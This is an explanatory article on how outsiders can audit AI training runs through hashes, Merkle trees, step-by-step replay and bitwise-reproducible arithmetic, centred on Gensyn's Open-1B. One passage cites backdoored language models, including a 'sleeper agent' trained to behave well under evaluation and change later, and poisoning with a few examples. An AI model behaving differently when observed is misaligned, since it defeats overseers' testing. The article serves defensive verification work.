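# Verifiable and reproducible AI training: how outsiders can check a training run they did not host

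## What there is to check in a training run, and who can check it

Verifiable training means training an AI model so that people who weren't involved can check how it was made. The trainer usually gives some account of which texts went in, which program processed them, and how long it ran. An outsider who wants to check that account (an auditor) has mostly had to take the trainer's word for it. Researchers are studying alternatives, including repeating parts of the training exactly, running statistical tests on files saved during training, having hardware sign a record of the code it ran, and constructing cryptographic proofs.

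Open-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, built for such checking. The company Gensyn released it in September 2026 with its training data, its code, copies of the model saved during training and a tool for repeating any single training step. Gensyn's paper, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), is the fullest technical account of such a run, but it is also a case for the company's own technology, because Gensyn has a commercial interest in verification.

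### One training step

A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts with random weights and improves them a little at a time.

In each training step, the computer runs one batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The loss is a single number for how bad the predictions were. For a language model, it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Open-1B finished with a loss of 2.58 on text kept out of training, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 13. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight went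 up slightly. The optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into new weights, then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

As an example, take a model with a single weight, *w*, that predicts *w* × *x*. The weight starts at 2, and the batch holds one example, *x* = 3, whose correct answer is 9. The prediction is 6, so the loss, here the squared error, is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising *w* lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. If it is 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, and the loss on the same example drops to about 6.05.

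Real optimisers also have a memory. Open-1B's is AdamW, a standard choice, and it keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

Each weight then moves by roughly the learning rate times m/√v, with a slight extra pull towards zero. An auditor therefore can't compute the next step from the weights alone, and also needs m, v and the run's position in the data. Together with the weights, these make up the training state, and a saved copy of it is a checkpoint.

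Write sₜ for the training state before step *t*, bₜ for the batch, and R for the recipe, which covers the model's design, the code and all the settings. A training run is then a chain in which every link has the same form:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, bₜ, R)

F must always give the same output for the same inputs. The numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the documents look random, but a program generates them all from one number, the seed. Anyone who runs the same generator with Open-1B's seed, 42, gets the same sequence.

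R also has to include rules that rarely apply and changes made during the run. Gensyn's recipe, for example, skips five updates whenever the gradient grows too large. This happened twice in 80,957 steps, so an auditor whose recipe omitted the rule would find ten steps they couldn't explain. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a much larger run by Marin, a project that develops its models in public. Its loss curve marks two changes to the data mixture, two increases in the length of text the model handles at once, and a switch in how the processors exchange data. An auditor can still check such a run if the record gives the step at which each change took effect, but the original plan alone would describe a different run.

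### The claim, and why the weights cannot settle it

An audit tests a claim of origin, namely that training from a specified starting state, with specified code, a specified seed and specified data in a specified order, produces exactly these weights. Most of what outsiders want to know about training is a weaker version of that claim. For instance, Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no synthetic data from language models and no open-source training datasets in pre-training its model MAI-Thinking-1 (pre-training is the first and longest stage, on general text). That may well be true, but nobody outside Microsoft can establish it by studying the finished model.

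Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that nobody can review a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reviews code, and that a developer can easily hide malicious behaviour among them. Testing the model can also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger will most likely never see it. Aguirre and Millet cite the "sleeper agent" that researchers at Anthropic trained to behave well during evaluation and to change later. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor, and Open-1B's training mix holds 332 million documents.

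Testing a finished model can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data, if the model recites it. Testing cannot prove that a text was left out, because a model may have trained on a book and still not recite it in response to the tester's prompts. Claims about what was left out are often the ones that matter to regulators and copyright holders. Aguirre and Millet point out that the EU AI Act and similar proposals require documentation about training, but whoever reads it has to trust the provider who wrote it.

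A provider may also deploy a different model from the one an auditor examined. This simpler problem has a standard solution once outsiders have access to the model files.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes. Its output for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the slightest change gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash, so two people can confirm that they hold identical copies of a large file by comparing only their hashes.

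A trainer can commit to a dataset by publishing its hash before anyone asks to see the data. The data can stay private, but the trainer can't later give an auditor a cleaned-up version, because its hash wouldn't match. If an outsider might guess the data, the trainer adds a random string before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash the guess and compare. But a commitment doesn't make the trainer's account of the run true. The trainer could publish the hash of a harmless dataset alongside the hash of weights trained on something else.

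A run has tens of thousands of batches, and an auditor may want to look at one of them. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the trainer commit to all of them with a single hash and still reveal them one at a time. Take four batches, and let ‖ mean writing one string after another:

h₀ = H(b₀), h₁ = H(b₁), h₂ = H(b₂), h₃ = H(b₃)
h₀₁ = H(h₀ ‖ h₁), h₂₃ = H(h₂ ‖ h₃)
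root = H(h₀₁ ‖ h₂₃)

The trainer publishes only the root. An auditor who wants to check b₂ receives that batch along with two hashes, h₃ and h₀₁. The auditor hashes b₂ to get h₂, joins h₂ to h₃ and hashes the pair to get h₂₃, then joins h₀₁ to h₂₃ and hashes that pair. The result matches the published root if the batch is the one the trainer committed to. Altering a single token in the batch would change all three computed hashes. The auditor never needs to see b₀, b₁ or b₃. For a run of 80,957 batches, the same procedure requires 17 accompanying hashes, or 544 bytes.

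The same tools work on training states. Gensyn computed a state hash at every step of Open-1B's training, covering the batch, weights, optimiser values and gradients. A trainer who publishes such a series of hashes commits to the state at every step, not only to the initial and final states.

### What outsiders can test at each level of disclosure

Donaghy and colleagues sort current models into three levels by how much their makers release, and add a fourth level where they place only their own. The scale comes from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in reproducibility. It licenses proprietary software for running AI models reproducibly, and in December 2025 the Gensyn Foundation began selling a token for a computing network that it advertises partly on its "deterministic verification". The levels are still useful because the boundaries between them follow what an outsider can do.

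| Level | What the trainer releases | Examples | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an app or programming interface | GPT, Claude, Gemini | How the model that the company is currently serving responds |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek | Behaviour and internal workings; whether two copies are identical |
| Open-source | Weights, data, code and recipe, often with checkpoints | OLMo, Apertus, Marin | The contents of the declared data; whether the recipe yields a similar model |
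| Fully auditable | All of these, plus a hash for each step and arithmetic that repeats exactly on other machines | Open-1B | Whether each declared step gives exactly the declared result |

Outsiders can already check a good deal about open-source models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit; Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions; and Marin, from the non-profit Open Athena. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin project assembled its training mixture from 152 open datasets. The register of sources and the processing code are public, so an outsider can look up whether a given source was included and which filters it passed through. Open data also helps diagnose unwanted behaviour. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had traced such behaviour back to individual examples using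 Ai2's open data from the later stages of training.

An outsider can even repeat the whole run if the model is small. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five models with their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It reports that pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing).

Unusually, Marin also publicly registers the loss it expects before a large run, then streams the measurements live while the model trains. Dial reports that the two previous large runs both ended within 1 percent of their targets. This is strong evidence that the team understands its method, and the public record makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards. But it is weak evidence of the model's origin, because the measurements come from the trainer's own machines, and a few hundred undisclosed documents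 among trillions of tokens would hardly change the loss curve.

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent evidence of how far an outsider can get with everything an open-source release provides. Google's team retrained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on its own chips with its own training software. Ai2's team co-authored the paper, so this was a cooperative exercise. The run started from Ai2's initial weights, took about 1.41 million steps over 5.93 trillion tokens, and ended with a loss that matched Ai2's published curve. Google's team aimed to match the important measurements, not the exact bits, and did so.

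The result is less reassuring as an audit, though, because the Google team had simplified the recipe in two places and, in their words, "the match held anyway". They used one smooth learning-rate schedule where Ai2 had joined two, and they used the publicly released version of the data mix. A separate run from different random starting weights also followed Ai2's curve closely for its first 50,000 steps. If a run can pass this test after two known changes to the recipe, it could presumably also pass after an undisclosed change, such as the addition of a handful of poisoned documents. At one point, a bug in the data loading made the new run appear to beat the original because the model was memorising text that it saw repeatedly, and only tests on held-out text exposed the problem.

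Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that all the information needed to reproduce Marin's Snowball model is public. "Reproduce" here means, as in most of science, following the method and getting a result of the same kind. An auditor looking for a small hidden change needs a stricter kind of reproduction, in which the second run produces an identical file.

### The comparison with software

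Software developers have a good answer to this problem. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, which computers run but hardly anyone can read. A user who downloads the binary wants to know that it came from the published source. In a reproducible build, the developers arrange the compilation so that everyone who repeats it gets the same file, bit for bit. This means removing accidental differences, such as the times and folder names that compilers tend to write into their output. Anyone can then recompile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the official copy, and a single outsider who finds a mismatch can warn everyone else.

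In model training, the data, code and seed correspond to a program's source code, and the weights correspond to the binary. Software companies already issue a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a product, and Aguirre and Millet (2024) wanted the same for AI. But they argued that nobody could validate such a list by retraining the model, as one can check software by rebuilding it, because retraining costs too much and does not produce the same weights. They proposed that security hardware certify the training as it happens.

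Both their objections had merit. Compiling a large program may take an ordinary computer a few hours, but training Open-1B, a tiny model by current standards, took 48 data-centre GPUs almost 28 days. Donaghy and colleagues consider replaying the entire run on one machine infeasible. Compilation is also easy to divide, since a compiler can handle most source files separately, whereas training doesn't seem to divide at all because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

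### Checking the steps out of order

A trainer cannot begin step 50,000 of a run until step 49,999 has produced its weights, no matter how many machines are available. Once the run is over, the state before step 50,000 is already saved on disk, so an auditor can check that step without repeating the earlier ones. The auditor loads the saved state, applies the recorded batch, and compares the result with the recorded next state.

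Each such check shows that if sₜ is right, then sₜ₊₁ is right. The auditor doesn't need to know how sₜ was produced. If the starting state s₀ is right and this conditional holds for every *t*, then by induction the final weights are right too. The checks can run in any order or at the same time, on computers whose owners have no contact with each other. Many parties can therefore check a run that took place on a single cluster, as Open-1B's did. Decentralised training is different because it spreads the training computation itself over machines with different owners.

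The argument also requires checks on the starting state and on the continuity between steps. A trainer could hide something in the supposedly random initial weights, so an auditor regenerates them from the seed. Each step must also start from the exact state in which the previous one ended. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could show the auditors of consecutive steps different, locally plausible pieces of history. To rule this out, both auditors check their copies of the shared state against the same entry in the published list of state hashes.

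Suppose the trainer in a four-step run computes s₁ and s₂ honestly, secretly trains on extra text and records the result as s₃, then continues honestly to s₄. Auditors who correctly replay the first, second and fourth steps will find nothing wrong. Only an auditor who replays the third step, by computing F(s₂, b₂, R), will get something other than s₃. Tampering anywhere leaves at least one false link, but someone has to check that link to find it, so even 80,956 successful checks out of 80,957 could miss the tampering.

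The main requirement for keeping the states is storage. Gensyn stored each of Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights in two bytes and each of the optimiser's two averages per weight in four bytes, so one training state takes about 16 gigabytes. Saving a state at every step would have taken about 1.3 petabytes. Gensyn instead published a checkpoint for every hundredth step, around 13 terabytes in total, and a state hash for every step. At 32 bytes each, the hashes would fill less than three megabytes. To check step 4,250, an auditor starts from the checkpoint at step 4,200 and replays the training from there, comparing hashes along the way. The checkpoints divide the run into roughly 810 such stretches, and a different person can check each one.

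All of this assumes that the auditor's replay matches the trainer's original run exactly. If even one of the roughly 129 billion bits in one of Open-1B's training states differs, the resulting hash will be no closer to the published one than an unrelated model's hash would be. Ordinary processors routinely produce such differences because different designs round sums differently. Even an honest trainer would therefore fail the audit unless both sides can make very different machines compute the same bits.

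## Arithmetic that gives the same bits on every machine

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, FP32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. There is also a leading digit, normally 1, that isn't stored, which makes 24 binary digits in all. That is enough to represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above that, FP32 can represent only every second whole number, and the computer rounds the others.

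Take the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. Added from left to right, it comes to zero:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

The true result of the first addition, 16,777,217, lies halfway between two numbers that FP32 can hold, and the usual rule for ties sends it back down to 16,777,216. In the other order the 1 survives:

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Two machines can get different sums from the same list of numbers and both be correct under IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow for FP32. The standard fixes the result of each single addition but not the order in which a program adds up a long list. The order can change the sum because floating-point addition is not associative.

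Training consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, typically with 2,048 or 5,632 terms in the layers of Open-1B. A GPU splits the sum among many small processing units and then combines their partial results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that software divides the same multiplication differently on chips with different numbers of cores, and that cache sizes and memory delays can also change the order of addition. At first only the last digit of some number differs, but the difference carries into the next layer, then through the optimiser into the weights, and from there into the next training step.

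The drift is usually small. When Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the type of GPU, their weights ended up 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133 for pairs trained on the same data in different orders. Most users would never notice the drift, but it still changes the hashes that an auditor compares.

### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as a laptop's processor and a data-centre GPU.

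Even determinism takes some effort. In some GPU programs, thousands of threads add their results to one memory cell in whatever order they finish. Other programs time several methods at the start and pick the fastest, which may differ between runs. AI frameworks have deterministic modes that avoid both problems. Confusingly, companies often advertise these modes as reproducibility. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, for instance, defines reproducible training as identical results with the same seed, data and hardware.

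An auditor with different hardware needs more than a fixed software version, a fixed seed and deterministic options. Srivastava and colleagues trained with these settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical results, but each type produced a different model.

### How RepOps removes the differences

RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, replaces the standard operations with versions that follow one convention on every supported machine. Open-1B's training ran on it throughout. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) first described RepOps, along with a protocol for settling disputes over a training step.

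The most important convention is the reduction order, the order in which a long sum is added up. To multiply two matrices A and B, the program computes, for every row *i* and column *j*,

C[i][j] = A[i][1] × B[1][j] + A[i][2] × B[2][j] + … + A[i][K] × B[K][j]

The entries of C don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute them in any order or all at once. Only the additions within one entry have to follow a fixed sequence. In the version that Arun and colleagues describe, one thread adds the K products of an entry from first to last. This gives up some parallelism, but large matrices still have plenty because a product with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has more than four million entries. The slowdown is worse on small matrices, which have too few entries to keep the GPU busy.

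A fixed order isn't enough if the individual operations differ. Many chips can compute a × b + c either as a single fused instruction, which rounds once at the end, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. Let a and b both be 1 + 2⁻¹², and let c be −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product a × b is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, which needs one more binary digit than FP32 has. With separate steps, the computer rounds the product to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and the final answer is 0. The fused instruction keeps the extra digit and returns 2⁻²⁴. Compilers choose between the two automatically, and the choice varies by chip. To avoid this mismatch, RepOps forbids the fused instruction everywhere.

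Machines also differ in how they handle very small numbers. The smallest positive normal FP32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller nonzero values are stored as subnormal numbers, which keep fewer digits and take some chips longer to process. By default, NVIDIA GPUs and CPUs keep subnormal numbers, while Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. If a program multiplies 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by 2⁻³⁰ and then by 2¹⁰⁰, an NVIDIA GPU returns 2⁻³⁰ and an Apple GPU returns 0. RepOps therefore sets subnormal numbers to zero on all machines.

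Such tiny values can easily arise in training. AdamW's running average of squared gradients, v, shrinks by 5 percent in every step where the gradient is zero, as it is for the input weights of any token that doesn't appear in the batch. Starting from 10⁻¹⁰, v would become subnormal after about 1,250 such steps. The difference would hardly matter to the model, but the state hash covers the optimiser's values, so an honest trainer would fail the audit.

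Getting the same random numbers on every machine requires a new kind of generator. A conventional one keeps a running state that changes with each draw. On a GPU, thousands of threads draw numbers in parallel, so which thread gets which number depends on how the chip divides the work. Srivastava and colleagues saw this happen across NVIDIA GPUs. With the same seed, five GPU types produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers. An older type began to differ at 40,961 numbers, and a second type at 69,633. They worked around this by generating long lists in pieces of at most 40,960.

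RepOps uses a counter-based generator instead. It computes the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so a thread can compute any number in the sequence without computing the earlier ones. This generator supplied the starting weights in Open-1B. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, is a common remedy for instability in low-precision training. Gensyn's team avoided it because it would have needed the same generator inside the optimiser too.

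Even division can give different results on different machines. To divide a list of numbers by 6, an ordinary processor divides each one and rounds correctly, while NVIDIA's software computes 1/6 once, rounds it, and multiplies each number by the result. In FP32, 5 ÷ 6 gives 0.83333331, but 5 × (1/6) gives 0.83333337. These are neighbouring FP32 numbers, and the first is closer to the exact answer. The two methods always agree when the divisor is a power of two, but Open-1B's training averaged gradients over groups of six for most of the run. Donaghy and colleagues made both the cluster and the auditor's replay multiply by the same precomputed constant. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the cosine, which standard libraries compute slightly differently.

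Donaghy and colleagues summarize their approach as finding the least capable machine in the set and making all the others behave like it. An NVIDIA GPU can imitate an Apple GPU by discarding subnormal numbers, whereas the reverse would be slow or impossible. The bits then agree, although the answer is sometimes less accurate than the more capable machine could have given. This approach also ties a run to the machines its designers planned for. If a future chip lacks a feature that all of today's supported chips have, new training runs could adopt its limits. But the record of Open-1B is already fixed, so the new chip would have to imitate the older convention in software to reproduce that run.

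Arun and colleagues tested the first version of RepOps on four NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time and only in FP32. They kept to FP32 because the method assumes that all the hardware follows one standard, and few chips do so at lower precision. By the time of Open-1B, Gensyn's team had extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple GPUs, and had found a way to use faster, less precise formats. Most of Open-1B's large matrix multiplications work on 8-bit integers and add up the products in 32-bit integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so its order doesn't matter as long as the total fits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total has room for more than 130,000 of them. One of the sums in the backward pass uses 64-bit integers in the same way. The rest of the model still uses floating-point numbers in a fixed order.

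### Correct rounding in RepDL

Arun and colleagues say RepOps adopts the approach of RepDL, a Microsoft Research library they credit as the first open-source library to make AI operations reproducible by controlling their order. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) explain its two rules in *RepDL*: correct rounding for basic operations and a fixed order for everything built from them.

Correct rounding means returning the representable number nearest to the true answer. The standard also specifies how to break ties, so any two implementations that round correctly return the same bits. Processors already round addition and multiplication correctly, but common libraries don't guarantee correct rounding for functions such as the logarithm. RepDL computes these functions to higher precision first or uses special mathematical libraries.

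According to Xie and colleagues, a sum has no such standard answer in practice, because methods that make the order irrelevant are too slow for general use in AI. RepDL therefore adds terms one after another by default. The researchers argue that this loses little speed when there are far more separate sums than processor cores. In ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, several layers compute 802,816 separate sums for a single image, while an NVIDIA A100 GPU has 6,912 cores. A second version, which adds the terms in pairs, suits layers with fewer sums. It has its own name in the library so that a program can't switch between the two by accident. Different arrangements of a formula also get separate names, because expressions such as (x − μ)/σ × w and (w/σ) × (x − μ) are equal on paper but can round differently.

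Unlike RepOps, RepDL keeps fused multiply-add on, because modern chips support it and it is more accurate. Either choice gives reproducible results if everyone makes the same one. But the two libraries' results won't match each other, so an auditor has to use the trainer's conventions, even where they are arbitrary.

RepDL is further from practical use than RepOps. It supports only FP32, and Xie and colleagues describe its slowdown as mild without giving measurements. The developers label Microsoft's *RepDL* a research project for academic and non-production purposes in its public repository.

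### Logging the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues instead leave each GPU's order of operations unchanged. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips appear in the last digits of the 64-bit result, and rounding usually removes them.

Rounding to a coarser format fails to make two machines' results match when the results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the format holds only whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. The first rounds to 2 and the second to 3, which turns a tiny difference into a large one. To prevent this, the trainer logs the direction of rounding. The auditor reads "down" in the log and also rounds to 2.

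The auditor must not follow the log for every value, however. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3 without the log, the trainer down and the auditor up. If the auditor copied the trainer's "down", it would get 2 instead. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise records "ignore". Each entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries have 243 combinations and fit in one byte, which has 256 possible values.

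The team tested this by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from random weights on 50,000 small images, and by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters, on about 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor got identical weights with every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti). The weights differed under ordinary FP32 training, and also under 64-bit training with rounding but no log, so the log was necessary.

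| For one training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log packed and compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The extra time is modest, but storage is a serious problem at scale. The GPT-2 log takes 20 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would fill more than 15 petabytes, over a thousand times the size of the model's published checkpoints. This estimate is low because Open-1B's layers produce more numbers per token than GPT-2's.

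The auditor needs almost none of the log. In an average step, the auditor had to correct about 25 values out of hundreds of millions of entries for ResNet-50, and about 21 out of tens of millions for GPT-2. But the trainer doesn't know in advance which entries the auditor will need. Coarser rounding makes boundary cases rarer. When the team also set the last five binary digits of each FP32 number to zero, the auditor had nothing to correct. This suggests that some runs could do without a log, but a run with vastly more operations would presumably hit a boundary eventually, and a single mismatch would change all later hashes.

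A dishonest trainer could also choose the log entries to produce the final model they prefer. With *n* boundary cases, there are up to 2ⁿ possible final models. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger small because all these models come from the declared data and settings and differ only in a few roundings. They don't prove that the choice is harmless, and leave the question to future research.

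Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits. The objection is fair because Srivastava and colleagues found their thresholds by experiment. Arun and colleagues also object to the size of the logs, but they attribute the GPT-2 figure to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The tested model had 117 million, so the storage problem is worse than they suggest.

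### Undocumented arithmetic in tensor cores

Modern GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in special circuits, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. These multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers and add up many products in one instruction. The inputs may be 16-bit numbers in the formats FP16 and BF16 (BF16 has the range of FP32 but only 8 binary digits of precision), or 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) points out that these circuits don't follow IEEE 754 and that their results differ even between generations from one manufacturer. A library that fixes the order of instructions can't change how the circuit does the arithmetic within each instruction.

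Researchers have worked out the rules by experiment. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, ran carefully chosen numbers through tensor cores. For example, they added 1, −1 and a very small number to find out how many digits the circuit keeps while adding. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, 2⁻²⁴ survived but 2⁻²⁵ was lost. The later Hopper generation, which includes the H100, keeps one more digit. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites earlier tests that counted one more digit than *Hawkeye* did for each chip, but found the same one-digit difference between them.

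The two generations also group their additions differently. For 16 products, an Ampere chip first adds eight of them to the running total, then adds the other eight to the result. A Hopper chip adds all 16 and the running total in a single stage. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a program that imitates the tensor core on an ordinary processor. In tests on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices, every bit matched. With this approach, the trainer can use normal, fast software without logging anything, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. Two of the researchers, Srivastava and Boneh, had also worked on the rounding logs, and they now list the logs' storage needs as a drawback. So far, Hawkeye reproduces only matrix multiplication. The team hasn't yet built it into a complete model,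 and operations such as attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, need more reverse engineering.

Part of that gap lies in the software above the tensor core. Most programs on NVIDIA GPUs leave matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, a closed library that splits long sums into pieces and then combines them. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (September 2026), Yang, Deng and colleagues worked out from the outside where cuBLAS splits the sums and the other choices that determine the order of addition. They used that description to write their own version in Triton, an open language for GPU programs. It matched cuBLAS bit for bit in all their tests on the H100, GB200 and GB300, in FP16, BF16 and an 8-bit format, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. Both programs ran on the same tensor cores in these tests, so the match shows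 that the team recovered the library's order but doesn't show that different chips agree.

The same team also changed Triton's compiler so that it enforces one order for sums. It adds numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 numbers this takes 10 rounds, whereas adding them one after another takes 1,023 steps, so a fixed order can still be fast. Of 27 programs tested across the GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10 percent of their speed without the fixed order, and five of the ten on the H100 ran faster than they did without it. The researchers also built two checkers, one for NVIDIA GPU code and one for AMD's, that compare compiled programs without running them to determine whether they will always give the same bits. The checkers are designed never to declare two programs equivalent if their results can differ, but they sometimes fail to recognise programs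 that are equivalent.

These reconstructions could go out of date because manufacturers don't promise to keep undocumented behaviour the same. Yang and colleagues note that a driver update can change the bits when the driver does the final translation into machine code. Xie and colleagues hope that the industry will standardise low-precision arithmetic. Without such a standard, an auditor who replays a run years later may need a model of the exact chip and software that the trainer used.

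### Sums that are exact in any order

If every addition is exact, neither the order of the additions nor the chip's own rounding rules can affect the result. Open-1B makes its additions exact by using integers. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do the same with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that both AMD's and NVIDIA's latest data-centre chips support. Each MXFP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with the other numbers in its group of 32.

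The chips add up products of these numbers in FP32. CertiSum writes every number in a row as a whole multiple of some small unit, so that a sum of products becomes a sum of whole numbers aₖ × bₖ. It then checks whether

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

No partial sum can be larger than this total, whatever order the chip uses. FP32 holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) exactly, so if the total stays within that limit, the 1 in the opening example could never get lost. If all the groups have the same scale, the largest product is 12 × 12 = 144, and about 116,000 such products fit within the limit. The condition fails when the scales vary widely. If one group in each row has a scale 1,024 times the smallest, a single product can reach about 151 million, which already exceeds the limit.

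The guarantee also requires the chip to start each sum at zero, leave exactly representable results unchanged, and not round intermediate results to a shorter format. CertiSum separately checks that no value becomes subnormal or too large for FP32.

Calculating the total for every sum would take about as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum uses an upper bound that takes less work. For each row it records the sum of the absolute values, the largest absolute value and the sum of the squares, which it can reuse in every sum that involves the row. Take the rows (1, −2, 3) and (2, 0, 1), for which the true total is 5. Multiplying the sum of the first row's absolute values by the second row's largest gives a bound of 6 × 2 = 12. Swapping the rows gives 3 × 3 = 9, and the sums of squares give √(14 × 5), or about 8.4. CertiSum uses the lowest of the three. If that bound is too high,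 the program tries tighter ones, and if those are also too high, it recomputes the sum exactly by a slower method and rounds once at the end. All the methods give the same bits because an exact sum has only one correct rounding.

In a test on educational web text, 99.2 percent of the results needed no more than 24 digits. The fast route is less common than that figure suggests, because CertiSum sends the attention calculations and nearly all the weight gradient calculations straight to the slower exact methods. These calculations make up 46 to 68 percent of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

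The researchers used CertiSum to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, with one GPU and with four. They did this once on web text and once on computer code. For each dataset, the losses were identical across the setups at every step, and so were the hashes of the final weights and optimiser values. With the manufacturers' own MXFP4 software, the losses differed from the first step, typically by about 1 percent and at one point by 20 percent. On AMD GPUs, the CertiSum results also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of GPUs and the division of work mid-run.

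Rhyner and colleagues measured speed only on the AMD chips. CertiSum made training steps 11.8 to 60.5 percent slower than similar MXFP4 training without the guarantee when inputs were larger, and 15.4 to 77.3 percent slower when they were smaller. At the larger sizes, it still matched or beat ordinary BF16 training because 4-bit arithmetic is so fast. It ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 and up to 1.70 times as fast as BF16 in deterministic mode. With small inputs the advantage sometimes disappeared, and in some four-GPU and two-GPU layouts CertiSum took up to 1.36 times as long as BF16. Training on code instead of web text lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16 to 22 percent, because more sums needed exact recomputation.

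### How the routes compare

| Route | Described by | Hardware covered | Number formats | What the trainer must do or store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Donaghy and colleagues | x86 and ARM processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 8-bit integers, BF16, FP32 | Train with the library; no rounding log |
| RepDL | Xie and colleagues | Processors and GPUs in general | FP32 | Train with the library; no rounding log |
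| Rounding logs | Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 64-bit, rounded to FP32 | Compute in 64 bits; store 20 to 96 MB per step in the tests |
| Hawkeye | Badash and colleagues | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU, imitated on a processor | FP16, BF16, FP8 | Disclose the type of GPU |
| CertiSum | Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | MXFP4 | Train with the software and record its use |

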